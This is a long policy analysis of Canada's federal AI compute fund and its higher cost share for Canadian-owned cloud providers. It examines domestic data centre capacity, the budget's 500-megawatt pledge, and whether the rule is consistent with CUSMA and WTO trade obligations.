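"It's the clearest definition we've seen," Vass Bednar, the Institute's managing director, told McIntyre for a report on 30 November, four days after the announcement. The Institute was already campaigning for Ottawa to stop treating foreign companies' local subsidiaries as Canadian, so the rule gave it a federal example to cite. Bednar's praise was for a definition clearer than earlier ones, so it doesn't conflict with the gaps Geist pointed out a day later in his critique of the fund's data protection.

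Early coverage doesn't show where most businesses stand on the rule, including Bell, TELUS, the smaller Canadian clouds and the AI companies that buy compute. The positions of the opposition parties and the Council of Canadian Innovators, which lobbies for Canadian technology companies, are also unclear. A quiet first week is weak evidence of either approval or indifference. Only health and life sciences companies can apply so far, and ISED has not publicly confirmed which providers qualify.

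The companies' interests are easier to identify than their opinions. Canadian-owned clouds gain a price advantage, while a new applicant that stays with a hyperscaler recovers a smaller share of its costs than it would have in the first phase. An applicant that already uses a Canadian-owned cloud gets a better rate without switching providers. AI companies may therefore disagree about the rule, and a business association that represents both kinds of applicant could find it hard to take a side.

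### The campaign to extend the definition

The Institute wants the government to apply similar criteria to federal contracts in general, and made its case to MPs in the week of the announcement. It had been arguing for this for some time. In *Who gets to count as ‘Canadian’ in tech procurement?*, Kervin (2026) reported on 5 November that the Institute wanted Ottawa to tighten the test for a Canadian company before that day's federal budget.

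Much more money than the fund's $1 billion depends on that test. Eight days after the budget, the Canadian Shield Institute pointed to the $25 billion Canada Strong Fund, which will invest partly in fast-growing Canadian companies, and to the government's goal of directing 70 percent of defence purchases to Canadian firms. The Institute argued that if local incorporation is enough to make a company Canadian, Lockheed Martin Canada and Walmart Canada qualify too.

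The Institute's main concern is where companies make their decisions. It cited the US steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, which moved in the fall of 2026 to idle finishing operations at Stelco, its Canadian subsidiary in Hamilton. But Canadian owners close plants too, so the Institute would need evidence that a Canadian owner in the same market would have kept the plant running.

The government could apply the wider definition to federal bids by limiting the Buy Canadian Policy's 10 percent price advantage to Canadian-owned companies. Microsoft Canada is currently eligible for it too. Suppose Microsoft Canada bids $1 million for a contract, a Canadian-owned cloud bids $1.05 million, and officials apply the advantage by lowering a bid by 10 percent when they compare prices. Microsoft wins if both bidders receive the advantage. If only the Canadian-owned cloud receives it, officials treat its bid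 as $945,000 and it wins. The government then pays $50,000 more than Microsoft bid.

Canadian technology associations have asked for something similar in federal purchasing. About a year before the fund's new rates existed, and before the government had defined who would qualify under its purchasing policy, they urged it to exclude foreign firms that rely on their Canadian staff to compete for contracts, according to the business news outlet The Logic.

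ISED limits the definition to the fund's subsidy and has not endorsed the wider use. It could not extend the definition to federal contracts on its own, because another minister, Joël Lightbound, is responsible for procurement. The tests for ownership and decision-making authority could apply to almost any supplier, but the tests for data and computing infrastructure make little sense for a company that sells steel or trucks.

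A stricter definition would also help Canadian companies only if departments bought from them. Ottawa shrank its last program for buying from startups and other innovative companies after departments repeatedly missed their spending obligations, The Logic reported in its 2025 budget coverage.

### AI capacity now running

The consulting firm BCG estimates that Canada has 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity. That estimate includes foreign-owned sites, so Canadian-owned providers have at most that much, and probably much less. Data centre companies measure size in megawatts because electricity limits how many machines a site can run. At two kilowatts per GPU, one megawatt runs about 500 GPUs.

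Figures for individual companies are incomplete. *Canada’s AI Boom Goes Industrial With Billion-Dollar Gigafactories and Sovereign Data Hubs* reports that HIVE, a bitcoin mining company that has moved into AI, runs about 5,500 GPUs for AI work. These would need roughly 11 megawatts of power. Some may be outside Canada, since HIVE has data centres abroad. HIVE also may not count as sovereign, because its shares trade publicly and it announced around the start of 2025 that it would move its head office from Vancouver to San Antonio, Texas. The move could count against it under ISED's test for decision-making authority.

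Bell and TELUS have stronger claims to be sovereign, but it is also hard to establish how much AI capacity they have running. Bell announced in 2025 that its first AI data centre, in Kamloops, British Columbia, would have 7 megawatts of capacity and use chips from the US designer Groq. Those chips run trained models quickly but are not meant for training new ones, so the site would suit a company that uses a model to answer customers' questions better than one that is building a model. TELUS opened an AI data centre in Rimouski, Québec, in September 2025.

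These amounts are probably enough for the health call. The first phase's two rounds of awards averaged $59 million. If the health call awards the same amount, all at the 80 percent rate, it would support about $74 million of compute. That would rent about 700 GPUs for three years at $4 per GPU-hour, and they would need 1.4 megawatts.

Individual companies could still have trouble finding the right machines. A medical imaging company might need 64 linked GPUs of one type for six weeks, in Canada, on a system that its hospital clients have approved. Four Canadian-owned clouds with 20 spare GPUs each would have enough chips between them, but none could run the job alone.

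The fund's uncommitted money could help rent roughly 10,500 GPUs for three years. That is nearly twice as many as HIVE runs for AI, so providers would probably have to add many more.

In June, the government's AI strategy said that smaller Canadian firms had "no affordable domestic option" for buying compute, The Logic reported. The phrase could mean that Canadian clouds charged too much or that they had too few machines to sell. The 80 percent rate deals with high prices for companies that win awards. If the main problem was a lack of machines, those companies may be unable to spend the larger subsidy.

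### Planned data centres

Announced projects are several times larger than everything now running. The rows in the table overlap and should not be added together.

| Capacity | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI data centres in Canada, any owner | 300 MW | Running |
| HIVE's AI computing | About 5,500 GPUs | Running, location and sovereign status unclear |
| HIVE, Grand Falls, New Brunswick | 50 MW | HIVE is converting an existing site |
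| TELUS, Vancouver and Kamloops | Three large sites | Planned, with federal support |
| Bell, Saskatchewan | 1,200 MW | Planned |
| Proposals linked to the June AI strategy | 850 MW by 2030, up to 2,300 MW later | Proposed |
| All announced projects, according to BCG | 3,500 to 4,000 MW | Mostly unbuilt |

The TELUS projects come under a federal program for data centres of more than 100 megawatts. The Government of Canada (2026) announced on 11 May 2026 that it and TELUS were advancing the projects. The next day, Solomon said that these sites would not supply the first 44 companies the fund supports, but that he hoped smaller firms would use such data centres as they opened, according to BetaKit. The 850-megawatt target comes from iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026), which described public-private deals still in development.

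BCG estimates that Canada will need about 1.3 gigawatts by 2030 to serve its own AI work, so the announced projects would be more than enough if companies built them under Canadian ownership. That is a lot to assume, since BCG also rates Canada as slow at permits and construction and warns that new power plants and transmission lines take years.

Provincial governments largely control the electricity supply. An article in the magazine Policy Options (2026) argues that Ottawa cannot announce sovereign data centres and assume the electricity will be available. It proposes agreements in which the federal government offers capital and long-term public-sector demand, and a province commits power in return. Ontario, Québec and Alberta would each need a different arrangement because their electricity systems differ.

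Even a finished data centre might not have room for the companies the fund supports. Operators of many large sites rent whole halls to one tenant for years, while a startup needs a cloud service that rents out a few dozen GPUs at a time. The tenant can also be foreign, and BCG sees exports as Canada's larger opportunity, estimating them at 1.7 to 6.7 gigawatts. If Bell leased most of its Saskatchewan site to a US AI company, Canadian-owned capacity would grow fourfold or more, but small Canadian companies would not have much more to rent.

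The federal program for large sites doesn't help small cloud providers much either. The Government of Canada's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* invites Canadian firms and consortia to propose sites, with preference for projects that have a clear path to completion. A provider with a few thousand GPUs is unlikely to plan a 100-megawatt site on its own, so the program better suits companies like Bell and TELUS.

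### The 500-megawatt pledge

In the budget of 5 November 2026, the government promised to help Canadian AI companies access 500 megawatts of sovereign compute. It said it would use "new financial tools, such as backstops and offtake agreements" (quoted by Scott in BetaKit). An offtake agreement is a promise to buy a project's output before the project exists. A backstop is a promise to cover some of the loss if the expected buyers fail to pay.

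The pledge responds to a problem that Sean Mullin called "chicken-and-egg". Mullin is a former economic adviser to the prime minister and helped design the 2024 compute strategy. Builders need very large commitments from customers before lenders will finance a data centre. Startups can't make such commitments, and builders have enough other buyers that they don't need startups. When capacity is as scarce as Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab described, a startup can lose its place to a larger buyer even if it can afford the hourly rate.

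Scott reported that the government seemed likely to pool smaller companies and guarantee their purchases. If 40 startups each promised to spend $1 million a year on compute for five years, a lender might trust only the ten strongest and finance a site on the basis of $10 million a year. With a federal guarantee, the lender could count all $40 million. If eight startups then failed and nobody replaced them, the government would owe up to $8 million a year for unused machines.

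Falling prices are a second risk for the government. A startup that committed to $4 per GPU-hour would want to leave if the market price dropped to $2.50 two years later. The government might have to cover the difference if the contract let the startup leave; otherwise, the startup would pay more than its competitors for the rest of the five years. These losses would be larger if new chips arrived faster.

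Mullin thought the target was reasonable. He said 500 megawatts would be a lot in 2026 but might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029, and that the government could spread it over several projects. Jaxson Khan of the advisory firm Aperture AI said the pledge could give Canada a strong competitive advantage if the government set the right terms. Both were commenting on the pledge before Solomon announced the 80 percent share.

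It is unclear when the 500 megawatts would be available, how much the guarantees would cost or which companies could use them. The government was still working out the plan when Scott reported on it, and no timetable appears to be public. "Sovereign" may not mean the same thing in the pledge as it does in the fund. If officials used a looser definition there, the government could guarantee contracts with a US-owned data centre in Canada while paying companies extra through the fund to avoid one.

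In December 2024 the previous government announced a plan on this scale, committing $15 billion in loans and equity for data centres backed by Canadian pension funds. It hoped to generate $45 billion in projects but never launched the program, and the 2025 budget did not revive it, according to The Logic. An official said then that Ottawa might offer individual projects a revenue guarantee or buy compute for its own use. Solomon was cautious about such support at the time, saying the government was not there "to be backstopping everybody". The 2026 pledge goes further because it covers compute for private AI companies.

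### Where the first-phase money went

ISED does not appear to have published how much of the first phase's $118 million went to customers of Canadian-owned clouds. ProposalForge lists the first 44 awards by company and amount but does not name the compute providers. A total for "Canadian compute" would not show the amount for Canadian-owned clouds either, because ISED counted hyperscalers' data centres in Canada as Canadian under the old rules.

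Without that figure, nobody outside ISED can tell how many customers the higher rate would have to move. If most first-phase companies already rented from Canadian-owned clouds, the fund will mainly pay more toward purchases they would have made anyway. On $1 million of eligible costs, it would pay $800,000 instead of about $667,000, and the extra $133,000 would not bring the provider a new customer. If almost all of them used hyperscalers, the higher rate could bring Canadian-owned clouds many new customers, who would compete for a limited number of machines.

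The same figure would be the natural baseline for judging the second phase. If 60 percent of second-phase spending went to Canadian-owned clouds, that would be a large change from a first-phase share of 15 percent but almost no change from 55 percent. ISED probably has most of the information it needs to calculate the first-phase share, since recipients that used domestic providers had to submit documents about them. It would still have to sort those providers by owner, which it had no reason to do under the old rules.

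### Can small contracts finance data centres?

The fund's contracts may be too small and too short to finance a data centre, which would weaken Solomon's argument that subsidised demand will bring investment.

BCG expects the announced 3.5 to 4 gigawatts to cost $80 billion to $110 billion, or about $23 million to $28 million per megawatt, excluding upgrades to the electricity grid. BCG doesn't specify the currency. If it means US dollars, the range is about C$32 million to C$39 million per megawatt. BetaKit has put Bell's Saskatchewan build-out at $50 billion, which would be a higher cost of about $42 million per megawatt if all the money goes into the 1.2-gigawatt site.

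| | Capacity | At $23 million per MW | At $42 million per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute the fund could still support at the 80 percent rate | 21 MW | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Threshold for the federal large-site program | 100 MW | $2.3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Budget 2026 pledge | 500 MW | $11.5 billion | $21 billion |

The fund's remaining $882 million equals 4 to 8 percent of the cost of 500 megawatts, which is clearly too little to pay for national capacity. But that comparison is a little unfair to the government's argument, because the fund would support about $1.1 billion of spending at Canadian-owned clouds, more than the cost of the 21 megawatts its customers would use. If one creditworthy company signed a single contract for all of that compute, a provider could probably borrow against that contract.

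The fund will instead divide the money among hundreds of companies, which will choose different providers and start at different times. A three-year project at the $5 million ceiling rents about 48 GPUs, which need less than a tenth of a megawatt. Filling a 100-megawatt site would take more than 1,000 such projects at once, but the fund can afford only about 220.

Ottawa has directly supported one much larger customer, Cohere. Its commitment of up to $240 million to the company is about twice what the fund awarded to 89 companies in its first phase. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood calls the data centre that Cohere is to use "multibillion-dollar". A builder can cite a customer that large when seeking a bank loan. But the arrangement helped finance a US company's data centre and didn't help startups that need 30 GPUs.

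The fund's timing makes it less useful for building new data centres. A data centre started in early 2027 might open in 2029, and the fund's second phase reportedly ends on 31 March 2030. The provider would have about a year of subsidised customers, while its lenders might expect repayment over ten years or more. It would also lose the remaining income from a three-year contract if the startup that signed it failed halfway through.

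Solomon's argument works better for a provider that already has a building with spare power. If it added 500 GPUs at $60,000 each, including the servers and network, it would spend $30 million. About ten projects at the fund's ceiling would fill them for three years and bring in $50 million, leaving $20 million for electricity, space, staff and interest. The provider could add the machines within months, well before the subsidy ends, and would still own them afterwards. Even if a few customers dropped out, it would have a good chance of recovering its money unless prices fell sharply.

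The fund is therefore more likely to put extra GPUs into existing Canadian data centres than to get new ones built. Providers would have found customers for some of those GPUs without the fund, especially while supply is tight. Sites of 100 megawatts or more will still need large tenants, or the guarantees that the government promised in the budget but has yet to design.

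## How have US providers and trade observers responded, and do trade agreements allow the rule?

The Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA) very probably allows Canada to pay a higher share for Canadian-owned clouds, because its main rules against discrimination do not cover subsidies. The World Trade Organization's services agreement has no such exclusion, so a challenge under it would have a better chance. The US government could also respond without a legal case, such as by imposing tariffs. Its complaints about similar Canadian measures predate the fund's new rates.

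### US positions before the rule

The large US cloud providers, the main US technology and business associations, the US Trade Representative and Canadian trade lawyers do not appear to have commented publicly on the November rule. Their earlier statements concern other measures and are only a guide to how they might respond to this one.

The US government position closest to this rule concerns Canada's early plans for a sovereign government cloud. Smith (2026), in *U.S. cites Canada's cloud sovereignty push as a trade irritant*, reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer included those plans in the annual list of foreign trade barriers he sent to Congress and President Trump on 31 March 2026. In August 2025, Shared Services Canada had asked suppliers whether they could keep federal data entirely in Canada, on systems not subject to any foreign law.

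Like the fund's rule, that proposal took the supplier's ownership into account. Its condition on foreign laws applied to providers "up to and including their ultimate parent corporations", as quoted in the Canadian Shield Institute's *Canadian sovereignty is an American trade irritant* (2026). But the proposal covered the government's own data and tested whether providers were exposed to foreign law, whereas the fund subsidises private companies' purchases and tests who owns the provider. Greer might find the fund's rule harder to accept, because Canada cannot defend it as a way to protect government records.

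More than ten years ago, the US government called Canada's decision to keep government email data in the country a trade barrier, according to the Canadian Shield Institute. Geist (2026) noted that the 2025 edition of the list had not mentioned Canadian control over data, and that the 2026 edition grouped Canada with more than 30 countries, including France, Japan and South Korea. He took this as a sign that the US government objected to a global trend more than to Canada in particular. However, Canada was one of only five countries listed for what he calls cloud procurement barriers.

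US industry groups object to such policies too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google, files comments each year for Greer's list. CCIA (2025) said the barriers its members face include restrictions on cloud services and requirements to keep data or infrastructure in a country. In 2026 it welcomed the list's attention to these issues and said it had identified 516 existing or proposed digital trade barriers in 61 countries (CCIA, 2026).

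*Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) reports that, less than a month before Solomon's announcement, a US group representing Amazon, Alphabet and Apple asked the White House to press Canada to drop "policies that favour Canadian tech companies and services". The group is very probably CCIA, which submitted its latest list on 28 October. The 80 percent rate closely fits the group's description, so CCIA may well object to it in the next round of comments.

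The US Chamber of Commerce has focused on Europe. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026), in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble*, argued that the European Union's proposed cloud law could sideline US providers, raise costs and slow innovation. A month later Heiber (2026), in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, objected to European steps that would keep US firms out of sensitive cloud work. Both arguments could apply to Canada, but less strongly, because the fund still pays up to half the bill when a company buys from a US provider's Canadian subsidiary.

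Canadian cloud policy isn't a priority for every US group. *Comments of ITIF* (Balbontin and Nagrath, 2026), a think tank's submission for the next edition of Greer's list, has a separate heading for Canada's Online Streaming Act, which regulates services such as Netflix, but none for Canadian cloud policy. ITIF has criticised ownership tests elsewhere.

### Sovereign clouds from US companies

US providers have answered concerns about sovereignty with technical and contractual promises, none of which changes who owns the companies. In December 2025 Microsoft said it would invest $19 billion in Canada between 2023 and 2027. It also promised to process more customer data in the country, offer stronger encryption and resist government orders that would interrupt its services.

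These promises could matter to a hospital software company that worries about losing access to its servers. Microsoft has the lawyers and money to fight an order that a small Canadian cloud provider could not afford to challenge. But Microsoft would have to obey a final US court order, and the CLOUD Act covers data it controls in Canada. In June 2025, one of its lawyers told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent.

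Amazon has gone further in Europe, where it opened a separate "European Sovereign Cloud" in Germany in early 2026, with its own local companies and staff. A Canadian version would probably still fail the fund's ownership test, because Amazon would own it.

Google and Oracle sell versions of their clouds that a local partner can run, which could help US providers reach customers who claim the 80 percent cost share. A Canadian-owned company that ran Google's software on its own servers might count as the provider, and Google would earn licence fees. US companies may prefer such partnerships to a trade dispute.

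IBM's Canadian arm has taken a softer public position than CCIA. Its chief technology officer, Manav Gupta, told The Logic in March 2026 that Canadian politicians' views on digital sovereignty had been "maturing", Smith reported. According to another headline in The Logic, an IBM executive holds that data sovereignty can't mean shutting out US technology giants.

### National treatment

Most trade agreements contain a duty called national treatment. Once a foreign company is in a market that the agreement covers, the government must treat it no worse than its domestic competitors. Canada, for instance, may not ordinarily apply stricter fire rules to Amazon's data centres than to Bell's.

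Without an exclusion for subsidies, the fund's rule would be hard to reconcile with that duty. If Microsoft Canada and a Canadian-owned cloud rented out the same chip in the same city at the same price, a customer would pay 50 cents of each eligible dollar at Microsoft and 20 cents at the Canadian-owned cloud. The only relevant difference may be who owns the provider. The subsidy for Microsoft's customers would not by itself satisfy the duty, because national treatment compares Microsoft with its Canadian competitor, not with a market without subsidies.

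Trade agreements usually give governments more freedom when they spend their own money. If ISED rented GPUs for its own researchers, the rental would be government procurement, which the CUSMA and WTO services rules exclude. A separate WTO agreement governs procurement between Canada and the United States, and it covers only listed departments and larger contracts. The fund does not count as procurement because a private company chooses the compute, signs the contract and uses the machines.

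Governments often subsidize domestic producers, and many trade agreements let them, so a subsidy paid directly to a Canadian cloud provider would be a familiar case. The fund instead pays the AI company, and the amount depends on which provider the company buys from. Microsoft could never apply for the grant, but it competes for customers who receive more government money if they choose a Canadian-owned provider.

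A 1958 trade ruling shows why it matters whether a subsidy goes to producers or buyers. Italy had offered cheap loans to farmers who bought Italian-made farm machinery, and Britain complained. A panel under the GATT, the treaty that governed trade in goods before the WTO, found that Italy had broken its national-treatment duty. The treaty let governments subsidise domestic producers, but the panel did not accept that this covered loans to buyers of domestic goods.

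The comparison with the fund is close but not exact. Italy's condition concerned where the tractor came from, while ISED's also concerns who owns the seller. More importantly, tractors are goods and cloud computing is a service. WTO rules prohibit subsidies conditional on using domestic rather than imported goods, but have no equivalent ban for services. Whether the fund complies therefore depends on the wording of each services rule.

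| Provision | What it requires | Excludes subsidies? | Likely result for the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSMA Article 15.3 | National treatment for cross-border services | Yes | Allowed |
| CUSMA Article 14.4 | National treatment for investors and their subsidiaries | Yes | Allowed |
| CUSMA Article 14.10 | No forced local purchasing by investors | No | Probably allowed, with some doubt |
| CUSMA Article 19.4 | Equal treatment of digital products | Yes | Allowed |
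| CUSMA Article 19.12 | No duty to use local computing facilities in order to do business | No | Very probably allowed |
| WTO services agreement, Article XVII | National treatment in the sectors a country lists | No | Open to a serious challenge |

### CUSMA's services and investment chapters

CUSMA covers foreign service companies under two chapters, depending on how they sell. Chapter 15 covers services sold across the border, such as GPU time in Virginia that a Toronto startup rents directly from a US company. Chapter 14 covers foreign investments, including Microsoft's subsidiary and data centres in Canada.

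The services and investment chapters both require national treatment, but neither applies that requirement to subsidies. Article 15.2 excludes subsidies and grants from the whole services chapter, and Article 14.12 excludes them from the investment chapter's national-treatment rule. Both exclusions also cover government-supported loans, which matters because ISED can make its contributions repayable.

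The strongest argument that the rule is lawful is that Canada, the United States and Mexico knew governments favour their own companies when they hand out subsidies, and chose to exclude that practice from these trade rules. The exclusions refer to subsidies that a government provides and do not require that the favoured seller receive them.

The United States could reply that the subsidy is separate from the condition on where companies buy computing. It would argue that Canada may choose which AI companies to support, and may even exclude US-owned ones, but may not use the money to steer companies away from US suppliers. This argument follows the logic of the tractor case. Its weakness is that the condition affects only companies that want the subsidy, so a panel would have to split one program into two measures to find a breach.

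A NAFTA tribunal ruled on a similar condition in 2007. Canada helped magazine publishers pay for postage, but only if they mailed their magazines through Canada Post. The US courier company UPS claimed that this discriminated against its Canadian subsidiary. A majority of the tribunal rejected the claim but relied heavily on NAFTA's exemption for cultural industries. Cloud computing is not a cultural industry, and the ruling doesn't settle whether a subsidy exclusion alone would have protected the postage program.

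Article 14.10 gives the United States a second argument, because the exclusion for subsidies does not cover it. The article bars governments from making certain benefits for an investor depend on buying local goods or reaching a level of "domestic content". The fund accepts foreign-owned applicants, so a US-owned health company in Montréal could receive 80 percent of its computing costs if it used a Canadian-owned cloud but only 50 percent if it used Amazon.

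The wording favours Canada here too. The article forbids governments to require investors outright to buy local goods or services, but its rule on benefits refers to buying local goods, and compute is a service. The United States could argue that "domestic content" includes services, or that the fund prefers Canadian technology, which the article also addresses. Canada could answer that the drafters mentioned services in one rule and left them out of the other. It could also say that its test concerns who owns the provider, not where the technology comes from, since most of the chips are American whoever owns the provider.

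Only the US government could bring these claims under CUSMA. NAFTA let US companies such as UPS sue Canada before a tribunal, but CUSMA, which replaced NAFTA, does not. Amazon or Microsoft would have to persuade the Office of the US Trade Representative to take up the case.

### CUSMA's digital trade chapter

Article 19.12 seems at first to conflict most directly with a rule about where data is stored. It prohibits a government from requiring a company to use or locate computing facilities in its territory "as a condition for conducting business in that territory". Unlike the matching article in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, it contains no exception for legitimate public policy goals.

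The fund does not impose such a condition. An AI company can train its model in Virginia and sell the product in Canada without breaking any rule, but it gets less public money, or none. A challenge would succeed only if a panel treated losing the subsidy as equal to a ban on doing business, and few companies depend on the fund enough for that to be true. Under its first-phase rules, the fund already paid more for compute in Canada than for compute abroad, apparently without a formal US complaint.

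Under Article 19.11, which is slightly broader, governments may not "prohibit or restrict" the transfer of data across borders for business purposes. A sovereign provider must keep the subsidised customer's data in Canada, and the United States might call this a restriction. But the provider and its customer accept the requirement in exchange for money, and the article has an exception for public policy goals.

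Article 19.4, the national-treatment rule for digital products, excludes subsidies. Even without that exclusion, the rule would be hard to apply to rented processing power because it covers products such as software, videos and sound recordings.

The November rule's main change was to add an ownership test to the location test, which none of these articles directly addresses. A requirement to keep data in Canada would raise questions mainly under the digital trade chapter, but a preference for Canadian owners among providers that already keep data there is more clearly a national treatment issue. CUSMA excludes subsidies from its national treatment obligations, while the WTO does not.

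### The WTO services agreement

The strongest argument that the rule is unlawful is based on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which binds WTO members including Canada and the United States. Each country lists the service sectors it has opened in a schedule. In those sectors, Article XVII requires the country to treat foreign services and suppliers no less favorably than its own ("national treatment"), unless the schedule states a limit.

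Canada's schedule covers computer services, including data processing, and sets no specific limits on national treatment for them. The schedule dates from the 1990s and does not mention cloud computing, but the United Nations classification behind it includes "time-sharing", in which customers paid to run jobs on someone else's computer. Renting GPUs by the hour is much the same service. Canada might argue that renting a whole server is equipment leasing, but WTO judges have been willing to apply old descriptions of services to new technology.

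GATS also protects the subsidiaries of US companies, even though they are Canadian corporations. The agreement treats a local company as foreign if foreigners own more than half of it or can appoint most of its directors. Microsoft Canada and OVHcloud's Canadian arm fit that description and are the kind of company the 50 percent rate covers.

The argument is that Canada promised equal treatment in this sector but pays a customer more for choosing a Canadian-owned cloud than for choosing an identical service from a foreign-owned one. Because this changes the conditions of competition in favour of the Canadian company, it is less favourable treatment under Article XVII.

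Canada's best reply may be that WTO members have never agreed on rules for services subsidies, although Article XV of GATS recognises that these subsidies can distort trade and calls for negotiations. Canada could say that governments would not have planned those talks if the national treatment duty in Article XVII already covered subsidies. However, the guidelines WTO members adopted for writing their schedules state that this duty applies to subsidies as it does to other measures. Several members also listed specific limits on subsidies in their schedules, which would have been unnecessary if the duty did not apply.

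The general reservations at the front of Canada's schedule apply to every sector and could narrow its promise. Unless one of them covers this kind of subsidy, Canada would have to argue that Canadian-owned and foreign-owned cloud providers are not "like" suppliers, or rely on an exception.

Canada could argue that the suppliers differ because a US court can order Microsoft's parent company to produce data from Canada. But ISED's reported tests do not measure this risk. A Canadian-owned cloud with a data centre in Ohio can pass them, while OVHcloud fails because its parent is French. This also weakens a defence under the GATS privacy exception, because Canada would have to show that the rule is necessary to protect personal data. Encryption, or a direct test of exposure to foreign legal demands, could protect that data with less discrimination.

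The challenger's case under Article XVII looks stronger than Canada's defence, but WTO panels have decided few disputes about services and apparently none about a subsidy like this one. The two sides could argue over how subsidies are treated, how cloud services are classified and which suppliers count as "like".

Winning a WTO case might not help the United States much. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. Canada could therefore appeal a loss to a body that cannot rule, which would leave the decision without legal force.

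A European Union complaint on OVHcloud's behalf could end in a binding decision, because the EU and Canada both belong to an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals. But the EU has little reason to file one while it considers preferences for European clouds and seeks closer ties with Canada. In late October 2026, the two sides announced that they had concluded a digital trade agreement, whose text officials are still reviewing (Geist, 2026, *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*). Geist expects it to follow earlier European agreements, but whether it covers ownership tests won't be clear until the text is published.

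Closer ties with Europe could also limit Canadian preferences. Geist (2026), in *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, asks readers to imagine that the United States had set the conditions attached to Canada's digital pivot towards the EU. Those conditions include an open Canadian cloud market and limits on a "Buy Canadian" approach to sovereign cloud. If Canada gave European companies equal treatment in government contracts, OVHcloud would have a good argument for equal treatment under the fund too.

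### A national security defence

Canada could also argue that it needs Canadian-owned compute for its security. CUSMA's Article 32.2 lets a country apply measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This wording gives Canada wide discretion, and the exception isn't limited to war or weapons. The US government has favoured broad readings of such exceptions in its own disputes, so it would be awkward for Washington to insist on a narrow one.

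The WTO exception is narrower because it applies only to specific situations, such as supplying a military or "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed. Canada might cite President Trump's threats to annex it by economic force, but it would still have to explain how making GPUs cheaper for a virtual health care company addresses those threats.

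Shared Services Canada prepared this defence in advance for the government's own cloud by invoking a national security exception for every stage of the purchase. Smith reported that this would exempt the purchase from the relevant limits in Canada's trade agreements. No similar step for the fund appears to be public. ISED would have less need for one under CUSMA, because of the subsidy exclusions, than under GATS.

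The government's explanations could support either side of the trade argument. Solomon's press secretary appealed to national interests, which sounds like a security reason, but Solomon's own aim of creating demand for Canadian-owned infrastructure sounds like industrial policy. Even the Canadian Shield Institute, which defends the sovereign government cloud, accepts that some Canadian measures are preferences for Canadian suppliers and fairly debatable as protectionism. The 80 percent rate is easier to describe as such a preference than a rule about government records is.

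### The CUSMA review

CUSMA remains in force, but its long-term future is uncertain. The agreement took effect on 1 July 2020 for 16 years, with a joint review after six. PwC's *Preparing for the CUSMA 2026 review* explains that if all three countries had agreed in 2026, they would have extended it to 2042. Without an extension, they must review it every year until it expires in 2036.

The United States declined to extend CUSMA on 1 July 2026 (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal's 'shortcomings'*). The parties' obligations under the agreement did not change, but annual reviews give Washington a regular occasion to ask for concessions. Any party can also leave with six months' notice. Days later, the Canadian government said it faced significant uncertainty about the next steps (Bergeron, 2026, *LeBlanc says Canada seeking clarity after U.S.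 opts for annual CUSMA review*).

Separate talks between Canada and the United States collapsed on 21 August, and US tariffs of 50 percent took effect on some Canadian goods. Those goods are worth about US$20 billion, according to Mendoza's *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (2026). On 22 August, CCIA said it was disappointed that the two governments had not reached an agreement (*Tech Industry Concerned About No Deal on Canadian Tariffs*, 2026).

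Digital policy was part of the talks but apparently not the main reason they failed. The US had sought "digital trade alignment", but Geist (2026), in *Culture Off the Table?*, concluded that it was not a major source of contention. Prime Minister Mark Carney pointed to late US demands on culture, cars and sovereignty. One dispute concerned rules that make streaming services promote Canadian content. By late August, Canada's trade minister said Washington had withdrawn its demand about those rules, while Greer said his real concern was the payments streaming companies must make.

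Sovereign cloud could become a larger issue. In October Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, described it, along with the Online Streaming Act, the Online News Act and control over data, as "the real battleground" with the United States. He said that Washington sees policies aimed at large technology companies as discriminatory, and that neutral policies are hard to design because so many of the largest companies are American, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks*. He spoke five weeks before the fund's rule, which does not target companies by size, so a small US cloud provider would get the same 50 percent rate as Amazon.

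### Pressure without a breach

The United States could impose tariffs over the rule without proving that it breaks CUSMA or any other trade agreement. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices it considers unreasonable or discriminatory and respond with tariffs. The Canadian Shield Institute notes that the United States used this power against Brazil in July 2026, partly because of Brazilian policies on digital trade and electronic payments. Such tariffs could break US trade commitments, but a Canadian legal challenge would take time, and exporters would face the tariffs in the meantime.

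The fund involves much less money than the tariffs of August 2026, which, at 50 percent on US$20 billion of goods, would cost up to US$10 billion a year if trade did not fall. The fund's remaining money could support about $370 million of compute a year for three years at the 80 percent rate, and US providers would have won only part of that business under equal rates. If a CUSMA panel ruled against Canada, the United States could normally withdraw benefits only in proportion to the trade it had lost.

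The fund alone is therefore unlikely to be a US priority. US providers have more reason to worry about its definition of sovereignty, especially if Ottawa applies it to federal contracts, as the Canadian Shield Institute wants. Smith reported that Greer's 2026 list already included the Buy Canadian Policy for contracts above $25 million. An ownership test in that policy would affect far more business than the fund does.

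Canada has given up digital policies under US pressure before. It withdrew its digital services tax in June 2025, days after Trump threatened to suspend trade talks, and a year later it announced plans to end the contributions its broadcasting regulator had required from streaming services. The Canadian Shield Institute's *We Need a Digital Strategy for the Trade War* (2026) criticizes Canada for always seeming to make digital concessions to protect car manufacturing or dairy farming. According to The Logic, Sean Mullin and Jaxson Khan, who helped design the 2024 compute strategy, have urged Ottawa to defend domestic buying policies in the CUSMA talks.

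Canada could easily concede the 80 percent rate in trade talks, because ISED can change its program guide without a vote in Parliament. Before the next call for proposals, ISED could return to a single rate for all compute in Canada, as in the first phase. Companies with signed agreements would probably keep their terms, but a Canadian cloud provider that had borrowed to buy GPUs would lose an advantage with future customers. Lenders may therefore give the higher rate less weight than if it were set in a law or a long contract.
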